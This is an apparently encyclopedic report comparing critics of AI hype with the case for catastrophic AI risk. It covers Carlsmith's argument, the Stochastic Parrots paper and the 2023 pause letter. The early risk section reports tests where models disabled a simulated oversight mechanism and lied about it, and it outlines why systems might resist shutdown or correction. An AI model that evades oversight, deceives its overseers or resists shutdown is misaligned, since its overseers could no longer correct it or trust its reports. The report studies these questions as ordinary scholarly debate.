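# Critics of AI Hype and the Arguments for Catastrophic Risk from AI

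## What the critics dispute, and with whom

AI hype consists of claims about what artificial intelligence can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, a loose group of linguists, computer scientists, sociologists and campaigners has argued that the AI industry depends on such claims and profits from them at the expense of workers, the public and democratic control. Over the same period, a different group, including academic scientists and the heads of AI firms, has warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. Many of the critics consider these warnings hype too.

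Most of the dispute concerns the large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots run on such models. Developers call a model an agent when they connect it to tools that let it carry out a series of actions towards a set task. "Artificial intelligence" covers much more. The linguist Emily Bender, one of the leading critics, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a 1955 grant proposal whose authors needed a single label for several unrelated projects, and says it is now applied to chess programs, protein-structure prediction, translation software and systems that purport to identify criminals from photographs.

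In this report, catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes mass death or lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is its extreme form, the chance of extinction or something comparably final. Writers on both sides blur the two. The critics contrast these risks with present harms, meaning damage that people already attribute to AI systems or how they are made, such as discrimination, exploitative data work, surveillance and pollution. They call opponents who expect AI to bring abundance "boosters" and those who expect disaster "doomers".

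### The argument for catastrophic risk

The worry is much older than the companies that now voice it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the usual modern version from the literature, roughly as follows.

1. AI systems may become far more capable than people. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the contested name for AI that matches people across most mental work; superintelligence, equally contested, is AI that far exceeds them. One possible path is recursive self-improvement, which I. J. Good described in 1965: AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn.
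2. Capability does not guarantee good ends. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, and training can instil something else. A system that pursues ends its makers or users did not intend is misaligned.
3. Most ends give a system a reason to acquire resources, avoid shutdown and keep its goals unchanged, because all of these help with nearly any task.
4. A misaligned system of sufficient ability would therefore resist correction, and people might lose control of it for good.

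Experiments provide some evidence of a gap between what people want and what training produces. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, human feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. These are small failures, and the game-playing agent was not seeking power.

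Laboratory tests have produced behaviour closer to the later steps. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it, though the instruction partly explains this. In February 2026, before the incidents of the following summer, the report concluded that systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would allow loss of control. The report defines abilities such as deception only by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming consciousness, so denying that machines have minds does not contradict any of the four steps.

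Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the argument a more exact form. He asks whether six things will all hold by 2070:

- People can affordably build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make plans, and that grasp what gaining power would bring.
- People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
- Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
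- Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
- The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
- That outcome amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assigns each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, then multiplies the probabilities. Six premises at 60 per cent each give a total of just under 5 per cent, and six at 70 per cent give nearly 12. So a person can find every premise more likely than not and still think catastrophe improbable, and modest changes to the probabilities can more than double the total. Carlsmith's own estimate, which he called highly unstable, was about 5 per cent in April 2021 and above 10 per cent by May 2022.

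Carlsmith also puts less weight than some earlier writers on recursive self-improvement. A runaway "intelligence explosion" is a tempting target for sceptics, but proving it impossible would rule out only one fast route to very capable systems and leave the rest of his argument intact. His argument does depend on AI systems seeking power. He contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

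Some objectors grant superintelligence for the sake of argument and dispute the last step, and Swoboda and colleagues collect their objections. Steven Pinker advises against building a doomsday computer. Blake Richards and colleagues note that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, and so would have reason to preserve them until machines ran the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a system far better than people at planning and persuasion would find ways around such dependence. That answer is fair if one grants superintelligence, but it doesn't address the period before, when weaker systems would still need access and permissions that people can withhold. Whether people would withhold them depends partly on commercial incentives, since *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that deployers may face pressure to skimp on safeguards that take time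 or money.

Misuse is a separate route to catastrophe that needs none of these steps, because a person with a harmful goal can use the system's abilities to pursue it. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues used an AI system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some of them possibly deadlier than known weapons. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon would take further work, but this kind of misuse doesn't require AGI or a machine with goals of any kind.

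### Four claims that usually travel together

Critics often reply with a single charge, that the firms say their product could kill everyone because they are selling it. At least four claims are related to that charge, about capability, motive, effect and policy, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

The critics' first contention is that many capability claims, meaning statements that a system can do a given task, are wrong. Bender argues that developers extrapolate from scores on finite test sets, and that without a theory of how a model produces its answers, the word "reasoning" may describe only how the testers interpret the output. She compares this to the experience of Joseph Weizenbaum, whose simple 1966 chatbot ELIZA turned users' statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Bender says people imagine a mind behind fluent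 text whether or not there is one.

Testing can settle much of this dispute for present systems, but the catastrophic-risk argument is mostly about later ones. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to what Bender calls "citations to the future." Buyers judge a car by the mileage it gets now, they argue, and only AI by what it will supposedly do later. This is a fair complaint about a sales pitch, but it works less well against a risk assessment, which has to be about the future to be useful.

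In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what, but rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, agree about the present state of the technology. The guests of one podcast are a narrow sample, though, and Bender and Hanna, who also dispute the current facts, fit neither group.

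The motive claim is that people who warn that AI is dangerous gain from the warning. A roofer who tells a householder that her roof leaks stands to earn from the repair. That is a good reason for her to check the roof, but it is no evidence that the roof is dry. Similarly, proof that a firm profits from calling its model dangerous is a reason to trust the firm's word less, but it has no bearing on what the model can do. Motive matters more when nobody else can check the claim, as when only the maker has tested the model.

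Both camps mishandle the question of whether commercial interests motivate warnings about AI. In *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) too quickly dismiss the suggestion that people raise the alarm to increase sales, saying that it ignores the true dynamics of the field. It is reasonable to ask about commercial interests, but they do not always favour raising the alarm. Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives typically played risks down, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known people warning about AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could criticise it freely. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* suggests that Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried kept themselves in the news by predicting an AI apocalypse, then allows that both might believe it.

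Some critics object to the effects of talk about catastrophic risk, whatever the speaker intends. The best-known objection, the distraction claim, is that such talk takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Another is that it concentrates power by making a few executives look like the only people fit to manage the danger. Swoboda and colleagues usefully ask whether the supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it draws anything away from present harms. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. That is a reason to check their evidence, but not to dismiss their questions. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) lists effects of exaggeration itself: misguided policy, artificially narrow research and public exposure to harmful products.

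The policy claim is that the proposed remedies are the wrong ones. Critics who make it often fear regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it to serve its own interests. Whether a warning is true doesn't determine whether the proposed remedy is good. Someone might think loss of control is a real danger and still oppose a licensing scheme that only the richest firms could meet.

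### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and so spreads them. The term comes from his essay "You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype", which Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* later took up in discussing AI doom. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its sellers promise, says criti-hype "both needs and feeds the hype".

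If a firm announces that its software reads emotions from faces, and a critic replies that it will let governments control crowds, both have told the public that the software works. Meanwhile, an employer may already be rejecting applicants based on the software's guesses, and a rule written for the crowd-control scenario would not help those applicants. The paper contrasts "wishful worries" like the critic's with the "actual agonies" of real products. It credits campaigners with shifting the focus of the European Union's AI Act from mass emotional manipulation, the concern of early drafts, towards the harms of existing emotion-recognition systems.

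Vinsel made the same complaint about language models in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions combined, and the Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Vinsel's article *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, described the two camps as "united in promoting feverish visions of the future". It advised managers to ask what anyone knew about the technology instead of how it could evolve. Vinsel has been as critical of fellow academics. In 2024, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained that those who denounce technological harms in public tend to study the newest hyped gadget instead of the things now hurting people.

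A warning is criti-hype only if it inflates the capability it describes. People who use the label often forget that they have to show this separately, and again as the systems change. In 2023 Vinsel objected that a newspaper report on changes in white-collar work contained no real evidence of them. Part of his scepticism has aged badly, since by mid-2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 46 per cent of American workers used general-purpose AI, up from 30 per cent the previous December. But he was still partly right, as national studies in Denmark and the United States found no discernible effect on total employment.

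### Who holds which claims

Bender, of the University of Washington, and Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, wrote *The AI Con* (2025) and come closest to making all four claims. They told KQED that boosters and doomers hold the same position, that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, with a different twist at the end. Bender and Hanna would rather talk about deepfake pornography, automated targeting in Gaza and machine-graded exams. They are right that both camps believe in very powerful AI, but boosters want to build it and doomers want to stop it, and that difference is most of what matters for policy.

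Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded Hanna's institute, focuses most on motive and effect. In June 2023, as Swoboda and colleagues report, she called the existential-risk narrative a diversion by the same people who put their money into AI companies. With the philosopher Émile Torres, she has also traced the pursuit of AGI to a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics. This second account of motive is in tension with the first, because a person who warns of extinction out of conviction is not, or not only, advertising. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, concentrates on effect and policy, above all on the power that a few firms gain over everyone else. Its case depends little on the capability claim, since a system can work badly and still entrench the company that owns it.

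Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, share much of the other critics' scepticism but not all of their politics. They decide whether something counts as AI by asking technical questions, such as whether its behaviour emerged from examples or a programmer specified it. Bender's article contrasts their view with that of Ali Alkhatib, who thinks this approach misses the point because AI is "an ideological project" to move authority away from individuals and towards centralised power. Narayanan and Kapoor think that some AI works and some is snake oil, so each product has to be judged separately. They expect even useful AI to change society gradually, because diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into ordinary use, is slow.

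Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is as critical as any of them of what language models can do. But he thinks machine intelligence is possible in principle (Bender quotes, with disapproval, his description of the brain as "a biological computer"), and he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. This is consistent with his criticism, because he thinks a system that doesn't yet work properly is dangerous when people put it in charge of important things.

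## The Stochastic Parrots paper and the claim that language models do not understand

Four researchers set out much of the critics' case two years before ChatGPT in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), whose subtitle asks whether language models can be too big. They submitted the paper in October 2020, according to *Stochastic Parrots* (Sánchez García and Gasser), and it appeared at a computing conference the following March. At the time, Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell, who is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". The other author, Angelina McMillan-Major, was Bender's colleague at the University of Washington. Bender's slides for a talk in Sweden (*On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, 2022) give Mitchell's real name and credit three more people whom the published paper does not list as authors.

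Language models were growing fast at the time. BERT, an early one, had 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 570 gigabytes, and by early 2021 Google's Switch-C had 1.6 trillion parameters. Bender and colleagues thought that researchers were building larger models because they scored higher on tests, and that hardly anyone was assessing the downsides.

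Much of the paper concerns the text that models learn from. Even a very large sample of the web is skewed, because some people write far more of it than others and developers filter what they collect. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Google cleaned the text behind Switch-C by discarding every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them sexual. This removed pornography, and probably also a good deal of writing by gay and transgender people, who use some of those words about themselves.

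The skew appears in models' output. BERT associated phrases about disabled people with negative words, and GPT-3 could continue a harmless prompt with abusive text. Auditors catch only some of this, partly because their automatic scoring tools have similar biases. One popular tool rated text as more toxic if it mentioned a marginalised group. Bender and colleagues called the backlog of unexamined text "documentation debt" and proposed that developers collect only as much as they could afford to document, but developers have since collected far more.

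The paper's best-known argument is that people make sense of language by working out what somebody meant by it, and do this automatically, even when nobody meant anything. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how often they occur together, with no reference to meaning. It calls the model a parrot because it repeats language without understanding it, and "stochastic" because the stitching follows probabilities. Readers who mistake the output for a person's testimony can do serious damage. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The translation was fluent, so the police could not tell from the text that it was wrong.

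### Two wrong numbers

The paper's environmental argument is about fairness as well as the amount of carbon emitted. It objects that people in the Maldives and Sudan suffer the effects of a warming climate, while developers build their largest models for English speakers and nothing similar for speakers of Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Bender and colleagues relied on a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that training one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly 57 times the 5 tonnes that the paper says an average person emits in a year.

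The estimate was about 88 times too high. It covered a neural architecture search, in which software tries out many designs for a model and keeps the best. Google had run the search, and David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, recalculated its emissions as 3.2 tonnes in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (April 2021). Strubell's team had assumed older chips in an average data centre and a search that tested full-sized models, when Google had tested much smaller ones. The Parrots paper also wrongly stated that Strubell's team had trained the model, when they had worked from another group's published description.

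Patterson's correction came out a month after "Stochastic Parrots", so Bender and colleagues could not have used it. Outsiders had to guess at figures Google already had in its records, which supports the paper's recommendation that developers report their energy use.

The journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), which Bender now cites on the water and energy demands of data centres, contained a bigger mistake. Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's roughly 88,000 residents. The writer Andy Masley challenged this in late 2025. The comparison had confused litres with cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger, and with the correct units the ratio is roughly one. Hao acknowledged the error.

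Both mistakes made the critics' case look stronger than it was, and many such mistakes would damage the credibility of critics who accuse the industry of inflating its numbers. On the separate matter of total demand, Bender cites the International Energy Agency's figure of 460 terawatt-hours for data centres in 2024 and says plainly that it covers all their uses, including those unrelated to AI.

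### How Gebru left Google

Google tried to stop its employees from publishing the Parrots paper, and by early December 2020 Gebru no longer worked there. She and the company disagree about how her employment ended.

Gebru told MIT Technology Review that Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, ordered her to retract the paper at a meeting on the Thursday before Thanksgiving. She spent the holiday writing a six-page reply to whatever objections she could gather, and asked for a conversation. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her only to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the names off it. On 2 December, Gebru learned from her direct reports that she had lost her job. Google had also cut off her company account.

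Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, gave staff a different account in an email that soon became public. He wrote that Gebru's team had sent the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that reviewers found it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her whom it had consulted, and said that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. He said Google had accepted her resignation.

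The two versions partly agree. Gebru has acknowledged setting conditions and mentioning a leaving date, but she had not resigned with immediate effect and regards what followed as a firing. She also rejected the charge that the paper overlooked relevant research, noting that it had 128 citations and that her team had sought comments from people who build large models and people likely to disagree. Patterson's recalculation, which Dean co-wrote, gives some support to Dean's complaint about efficiency, but it was still unpublished when Google demanded the retraction.

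Gebru doubts that the paper was the only cause of her dismissal, and has described two years of conflict over how Google treated women and Black employees. By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition that called the dismissal "unprecedented research censorship". Google also dismissed Mitchell the following February. The episode persuaded many critics that a company can't be trusted to study the faults of its own product. That conclusion is reasonable, but whether the paper was right about language depends on an argument Bender had already made.

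### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller made that argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which won a prize at the main conference in their field. They distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they take to be the speaker's communicative intent.

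They represent this as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), in which *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent it can convey. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. A model's training text contains a vast number of expressions but no intents, so they conclude that a system trained only on such text has no way to learn which intents the expressions convey.

The octopus thought experiment illustrates the point. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the messages are about, but it is extremely good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

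The octopus handles small talk well. When A reports that she has built a catapult for coconuts, it sends the sort of praise that B used to send for earlier inventions, and A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. One day a bear attacks her, and she urgently asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is and cannot work out from the old messages which words would help, so the deception fails once A needs an answer that works in the world.

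The octopus story updates John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Searle wanted to show that following rules isn't understanding, however good the answers are. Bender and Koller replace the rule book with learned statistics. They also expect the answers to get worse, which Searle's argument did not require. This makes their argument easier to test. It also makes it easy to confuse the claim that the octopus doesn't mean anything by its messages with the claim that there are useful things it will never be able to do, though someone could accept the first without the second.

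The argument is also limited to systems that learn from form alone. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training data included more than form. Developers have since trained models on images paired with text. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed, such as computer code that passes its tests. Such training gives a model some information about whether its outputs work. How much this matters is open to debate, but even if the original argument was sound, it no longer covers the systems that people use.

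### What the argument predicted

Bender and Koller illustrated their argument by asking GPT-2 for help against a bear, and it gave useless replies. They also asked it to complete "three plus five equals". It could not do so reliably, and they suggested that no pure language model could.

Within months this looked wrong. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was a pure language model in their sense, trained only to predict text. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, it got essentially all two-digit additions right and about four-fifths of three-digit ones. The drop suggests that it had not learned addition the way a schoolchild does, but predicting text had still taken it further than they had expected such systems to get.

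The Parrots paper claimed more broadly that no intention to communicate lies behind a language model's text, and no "model of the world" or of what the reader is thinking. Bender and colleagues said this had to be so because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That reason is relevant to intent and the reader's state of mind, but not obviously to a model of the world, since a system might learn how things are arranged without ever having shared a thought with anyone.

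Researchers began to look inside models for such arrangements. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from games of Othello, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. The moves it predicted were legal more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Because it might have memorised sequences, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model without any game that began with it. The model still played legally in games that began with that move.

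Li's team then trained a probe, a second and much smaller program, to identify what was on each square from the model's internal activity. It was almost always right. This alone proves little, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. So the team changed the internal activity to match a board with one disc flipped, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. The model had evidently formed something like a representation of the board from lists of moves, and was using it to predict legal moves.

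Othello is a small, closed world in which the moves fully determine the position, whereas ordinary text describes ordinary life much less completely. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) probed Llama 2, a general-purpose model, and recovered the approximate latitude and longitude of cities from its activity as it processed their names. Because this result is a correlation, it is weaker evidence than Li's intervention. Neither study shows that a language model means anything by its words, but together they make it hard to maintain that a system trained on form can't contain a model of what the form describes.

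Mathematics is a harder test of ability, because a proof is either valid or not, whether or not the marker imagines a mind behind it. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Both scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, and the models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. The contest's own markers graded Google's proofs, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. Both models failed on the sixth problem, and contest problems are easier than research in one respect, because somebody already knows they have a solution. Models have since become better at mathematics.

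Bender did not change her view. In a January 2026 article, she writes that chatbots are still "only manipulating linguistic form", as ELIZA did in 1966, although she grants that they are more complex. She still disputes the word "reasoning" and wants tests severe enough to expose failure. That is a sensible request, but the Olympiad comes close to being such a test, and the result was the opposite of what one would expect from the octopus thought experiment.

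A footnote in the same article shows how hard it now is for any result to count against Bender's claim. It uses a well-known example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence". In that sentence "they" means the police, but if "feared" is replaced with "advocated", it means the protestors. Translating the sentence into French requires knowing which group is meant. Bender says that surface patterns can approximate the answer but that the general case requires understanding. A correct translation can then be attributed to approximation and a wrong one to a lack of understanding, so the claim can no longer be used to predict what a system will be unable to do.

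The claim that a language model has no communicative intent may well be true, and no exam result could refute it. But the argument that language models do not understand failed as a forecast of what they could do. Critics are still right to make the more modest complaint that fluent systems make mistakes no fluent person would make, and that readers are bad at noticing them.

### From the parrot to the con

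In December 2022 Sam Altman responded to the phrase by posting "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender reads this as an attempt to save OpenAI's claims for its chatbot by taking a lower view of people. She argues that the computer is only the latest machine that people have mistaken for themselves. Descartes described the nervous system as hydraulic machinery, Herbert Spencer compared it to a piano, and twentieth-century writers compared it to telephone wiring. This history is a good reason to be wary of the computer metaphor, but the failure of earlier comparisons doesn't prove that this one is wrong.

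A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, repeats Altman's point at greater length. It argues that people also learn by association, so learning by association can't rule out intelligence. It adds that Bender and Hanna discuss text prediction and ignore what models gain from reinforcement learning. The second objection is better, because we can see that later training affects what a model can do without settling how brains work.

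The argument later moved from a conference paper to a popular book, *The AI Con*, which Bender and Hanna finished in late 2024. It opens at a forum that Senator Chuck Schumer held in Washington a year earlier. Schumer asked the scientists, executives and campaigners present for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will kill everyone or do something comparably bad. Their answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna say that such numbers come from fantasy, and that talk of p(doom) is "a ruse" to distract people from harm being done now.

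Critics of AI hype contrast catastrophic risk with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters in January 2020. Facial recognition software had searched 49 million photographs and matched his driving licence photo to a still from a shop theft that someone else had committed. Three years later, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff on a similar match and held her for eleven hours. She was eight months pregnant, and the thief in the footage was not visibly pregnant.

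The answers in Schumer's room ranged from 0 to 90, which is a fair reason to distrust any one of them. But that only makes the risk uncertain, and it could still be high. The Detroit arrests have no bearing on how high it is.

The book's sixth chapter discusses boosters and doomers. Its title quotes the computer HAL refusing an order in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and its subtitle says that neither camp makes sense. The chapter pairs the camps because both, as Bender and Hanna told KQED, believe AI is inevitable. This pairing has become one of the book's most popular ideas. netwars' *The AI Con* (2025) approves of it on the ground that both camps ignore present harm, and *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event* (2025) counts it among the best things in the book.

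The charge of treating larger models as inevitable fits some people who warn of catastrophe much better than others. The head of a laboratory who warns of extinction while raising money for a larger model does seem to treat that model as inevitable. Someone who campaigns for a halt can't, because there would be no point in asking for one. In a passage from the chapter that Eye quotes, Bender and Hanna say that people worried about humanity's future ought to be working to cut carbon emissions, and that "Instead what we see is a mad dash towards ever-larger models". But it is the firms that are rushing to build these models, and many of the people most worried about catastrophe want to stop them. In 2021 Bender and her colleagues also urged the field to look beyond ever larger models. The two groups could have found a policy in common there, although Bender and her colleagues publicly rejected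 the 2023 pause letter and its reasoning.

If, as Bender argues, "AI" names no coherent set of technologies, then both camps are making predictions about nothing in particular. Her January 2026 article also explains why the label is useful to sellers. Chatbots answer questions on any subject and seem to have minds, so software sold as a way to identify future criminals gains some of their credibility when it is also called "AI". Buyers are much harder to fool if they ask exactly what a product automates and how it was tested. *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from Bender and Hanna's book, accepts that some well-tested tools pass this scrutiny, including spell-checkers and programs that show radiologists where to look on a scan.

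She is less convincing about generality. She separates three things that researchers mean by it: a system that works on new data of the same kind, a method that developers can apply to many kinds of data, and a machine that learns as flexibly as a person. She says that only the last is a fantasy, and that the systems sold as AI are all separate and built for a purpose. This is true of a chess engine or a protein-folding program, but it is an odd description of a single language model that translates, writes code and proves theorems. The Parrots paper had already described how developers could use such models to summarise or answer questions with few or no examples. People can describe that ability and worry about it without calling it "artificial intelligence".

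### Whether harm needs understanding

Bender and Hanna introduce p(doom) as a trope about machines "with minds of their own" killing everyone. This suggests an inference that many readers draw from their work: a machine would have to understand what it was doing to threaten humanity, and language models don't understand anything, so they don't threaten humanity. On this view, saying that they do is either a mistake or a sales pitch. According to the notes on the Berkeley launch, the statistician Cosma Shalizi has made a version of this argument, comparing a call to shut AI down to raving that library card catalogues must be put in steel cages before they turn feral.

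The weak step is the assumption that a system must understand what it is doing to be a threat. A chess program can beat every living human player by finding good moves, with no notion of what chess is or why anyone would want to win. Likewise, the argument for catastrophic risk doesn't require a system to grasp what its actions mean. In cases of misuse, a person supplies the intent. Whether a model has goals of its own in any useful sense is a separate question, which became pressing with the Hugging Face break-in of 2026.

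A card catalogue is a poor comparison for the same reason. It does nothing until a reader opens a drawer, whereas people now give AI agents access to bank accounts and tell them to keep working until the job is done.

The critics' own work contains some of the best evidence that a system can do harm without understanding. A man went to jail because the translation software did not understand "good morning". The Parrots paper also describes an experiment by Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who got GPT-3 to write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. Extremists could cheaply fill a recruitment site with such text and make newcomers feel that they had company. The paper ends by warning of "extreme harms" from software that convincingly imitates people. These dangers are far smaller than extinction, but they all come from systems that manipulate only form, so they disprove the general rule that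 a machine must understand in order to do damage.

A language model's lack of understanding can make things worse when people let it make decisions. Bender gives the example of Albania, where Prime Minister Edi Rama announced in September 2025 that a chatbot called Diella would become a minister and decide on public contracts, to prevent corruption. If the decisions need judgement, she says, officials have replaced their own with something between a lottery and a repetition of old biases. Her point is about accountability, but someone worried about catastrophe would make much the same point about an AI system in charge of a power grid or an arsenal.

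Critics have a better argument, which is about competence. The octopus failed when something happened that its messages had not prepared it for. Language models may likewise do well where they have had plenty of examples but be unreliable in the long, novel undertakings that a seizure of power would involve, with people actively trying to stop them. That would make catastrophe less likely, and the argument doesn't require a theory of meaning. But it depends on how well systems perform at a given date, so critics who rely on it have to keep checking the results, and earlier forecasts underestimated what systems could do with form alone.

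## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the distraction claim

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, is the best-known call to slow AI down. It cites "Stochastic Parrots", by Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, first among research showing that AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". The four objected that the letter would distract people from the harm AI companies were already doing. Critics have since made the same charge against many warnings of catastrophe, including those of September 2026.

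### The letter and the reply

The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. If they did not stop quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to agree on safety rules that would make any complying system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

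The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when the press reported it a week later. Kahn (2023), in Fortune, named Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak first. The Decoder also listed the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Gary Marcus, and three people from DeepMind, but nobody from OpenAI. A few signatures were false. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, these included Yann LeCun's and Xi Jinping's, and the institute then began to verify signatures. The count has since reached 31,810.

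Musk's involvement made the letter easy to distrust. His foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor that year, and he had left OpenAI on bad terms. Within months of the letter, he announced his own AI company. He therefore had a commercial reason to want OpenAI held back, but that does not show why the others signed. *Why They're Worried* (2023), based on interviews with some of the experts who signed, found that they did not all share the existential fears expressed in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, valued it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to risks and possible regulation, even if the moratorium failed, as it did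 when no major laboratory paused.

Bender, Gebru and their co-authors published their reply on 31 March through Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with parts of the letter, including its call for watermarks, which they had proposed themselves, and its view that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI. But they argued that phrases like "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and made machines seem to act on their own, when people build and deploy them and should answer for the results. They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future.

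They said the letter did not address three harms: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. The letter does omit the first, but it addresses the other two. Its first question is whether to let machines fill "our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and its objection to unelected technology leaders is an objection to concentrated power.

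Instead of a pause, Bender and her co-authors wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output. They denied that the race to build larger models was "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

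Mitchell made a more practical objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The letter gave no measure, and a developer can't be sure how capable a model will be before training it. She added that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

### One sentence about extinction

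On 30 May 2023 another non-profit organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*. It is 22 words long and proposes no policy. In it, the signatories ask the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", along with other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The centre wanted to make such concerns easier to voice and to show people who held them how many others did.

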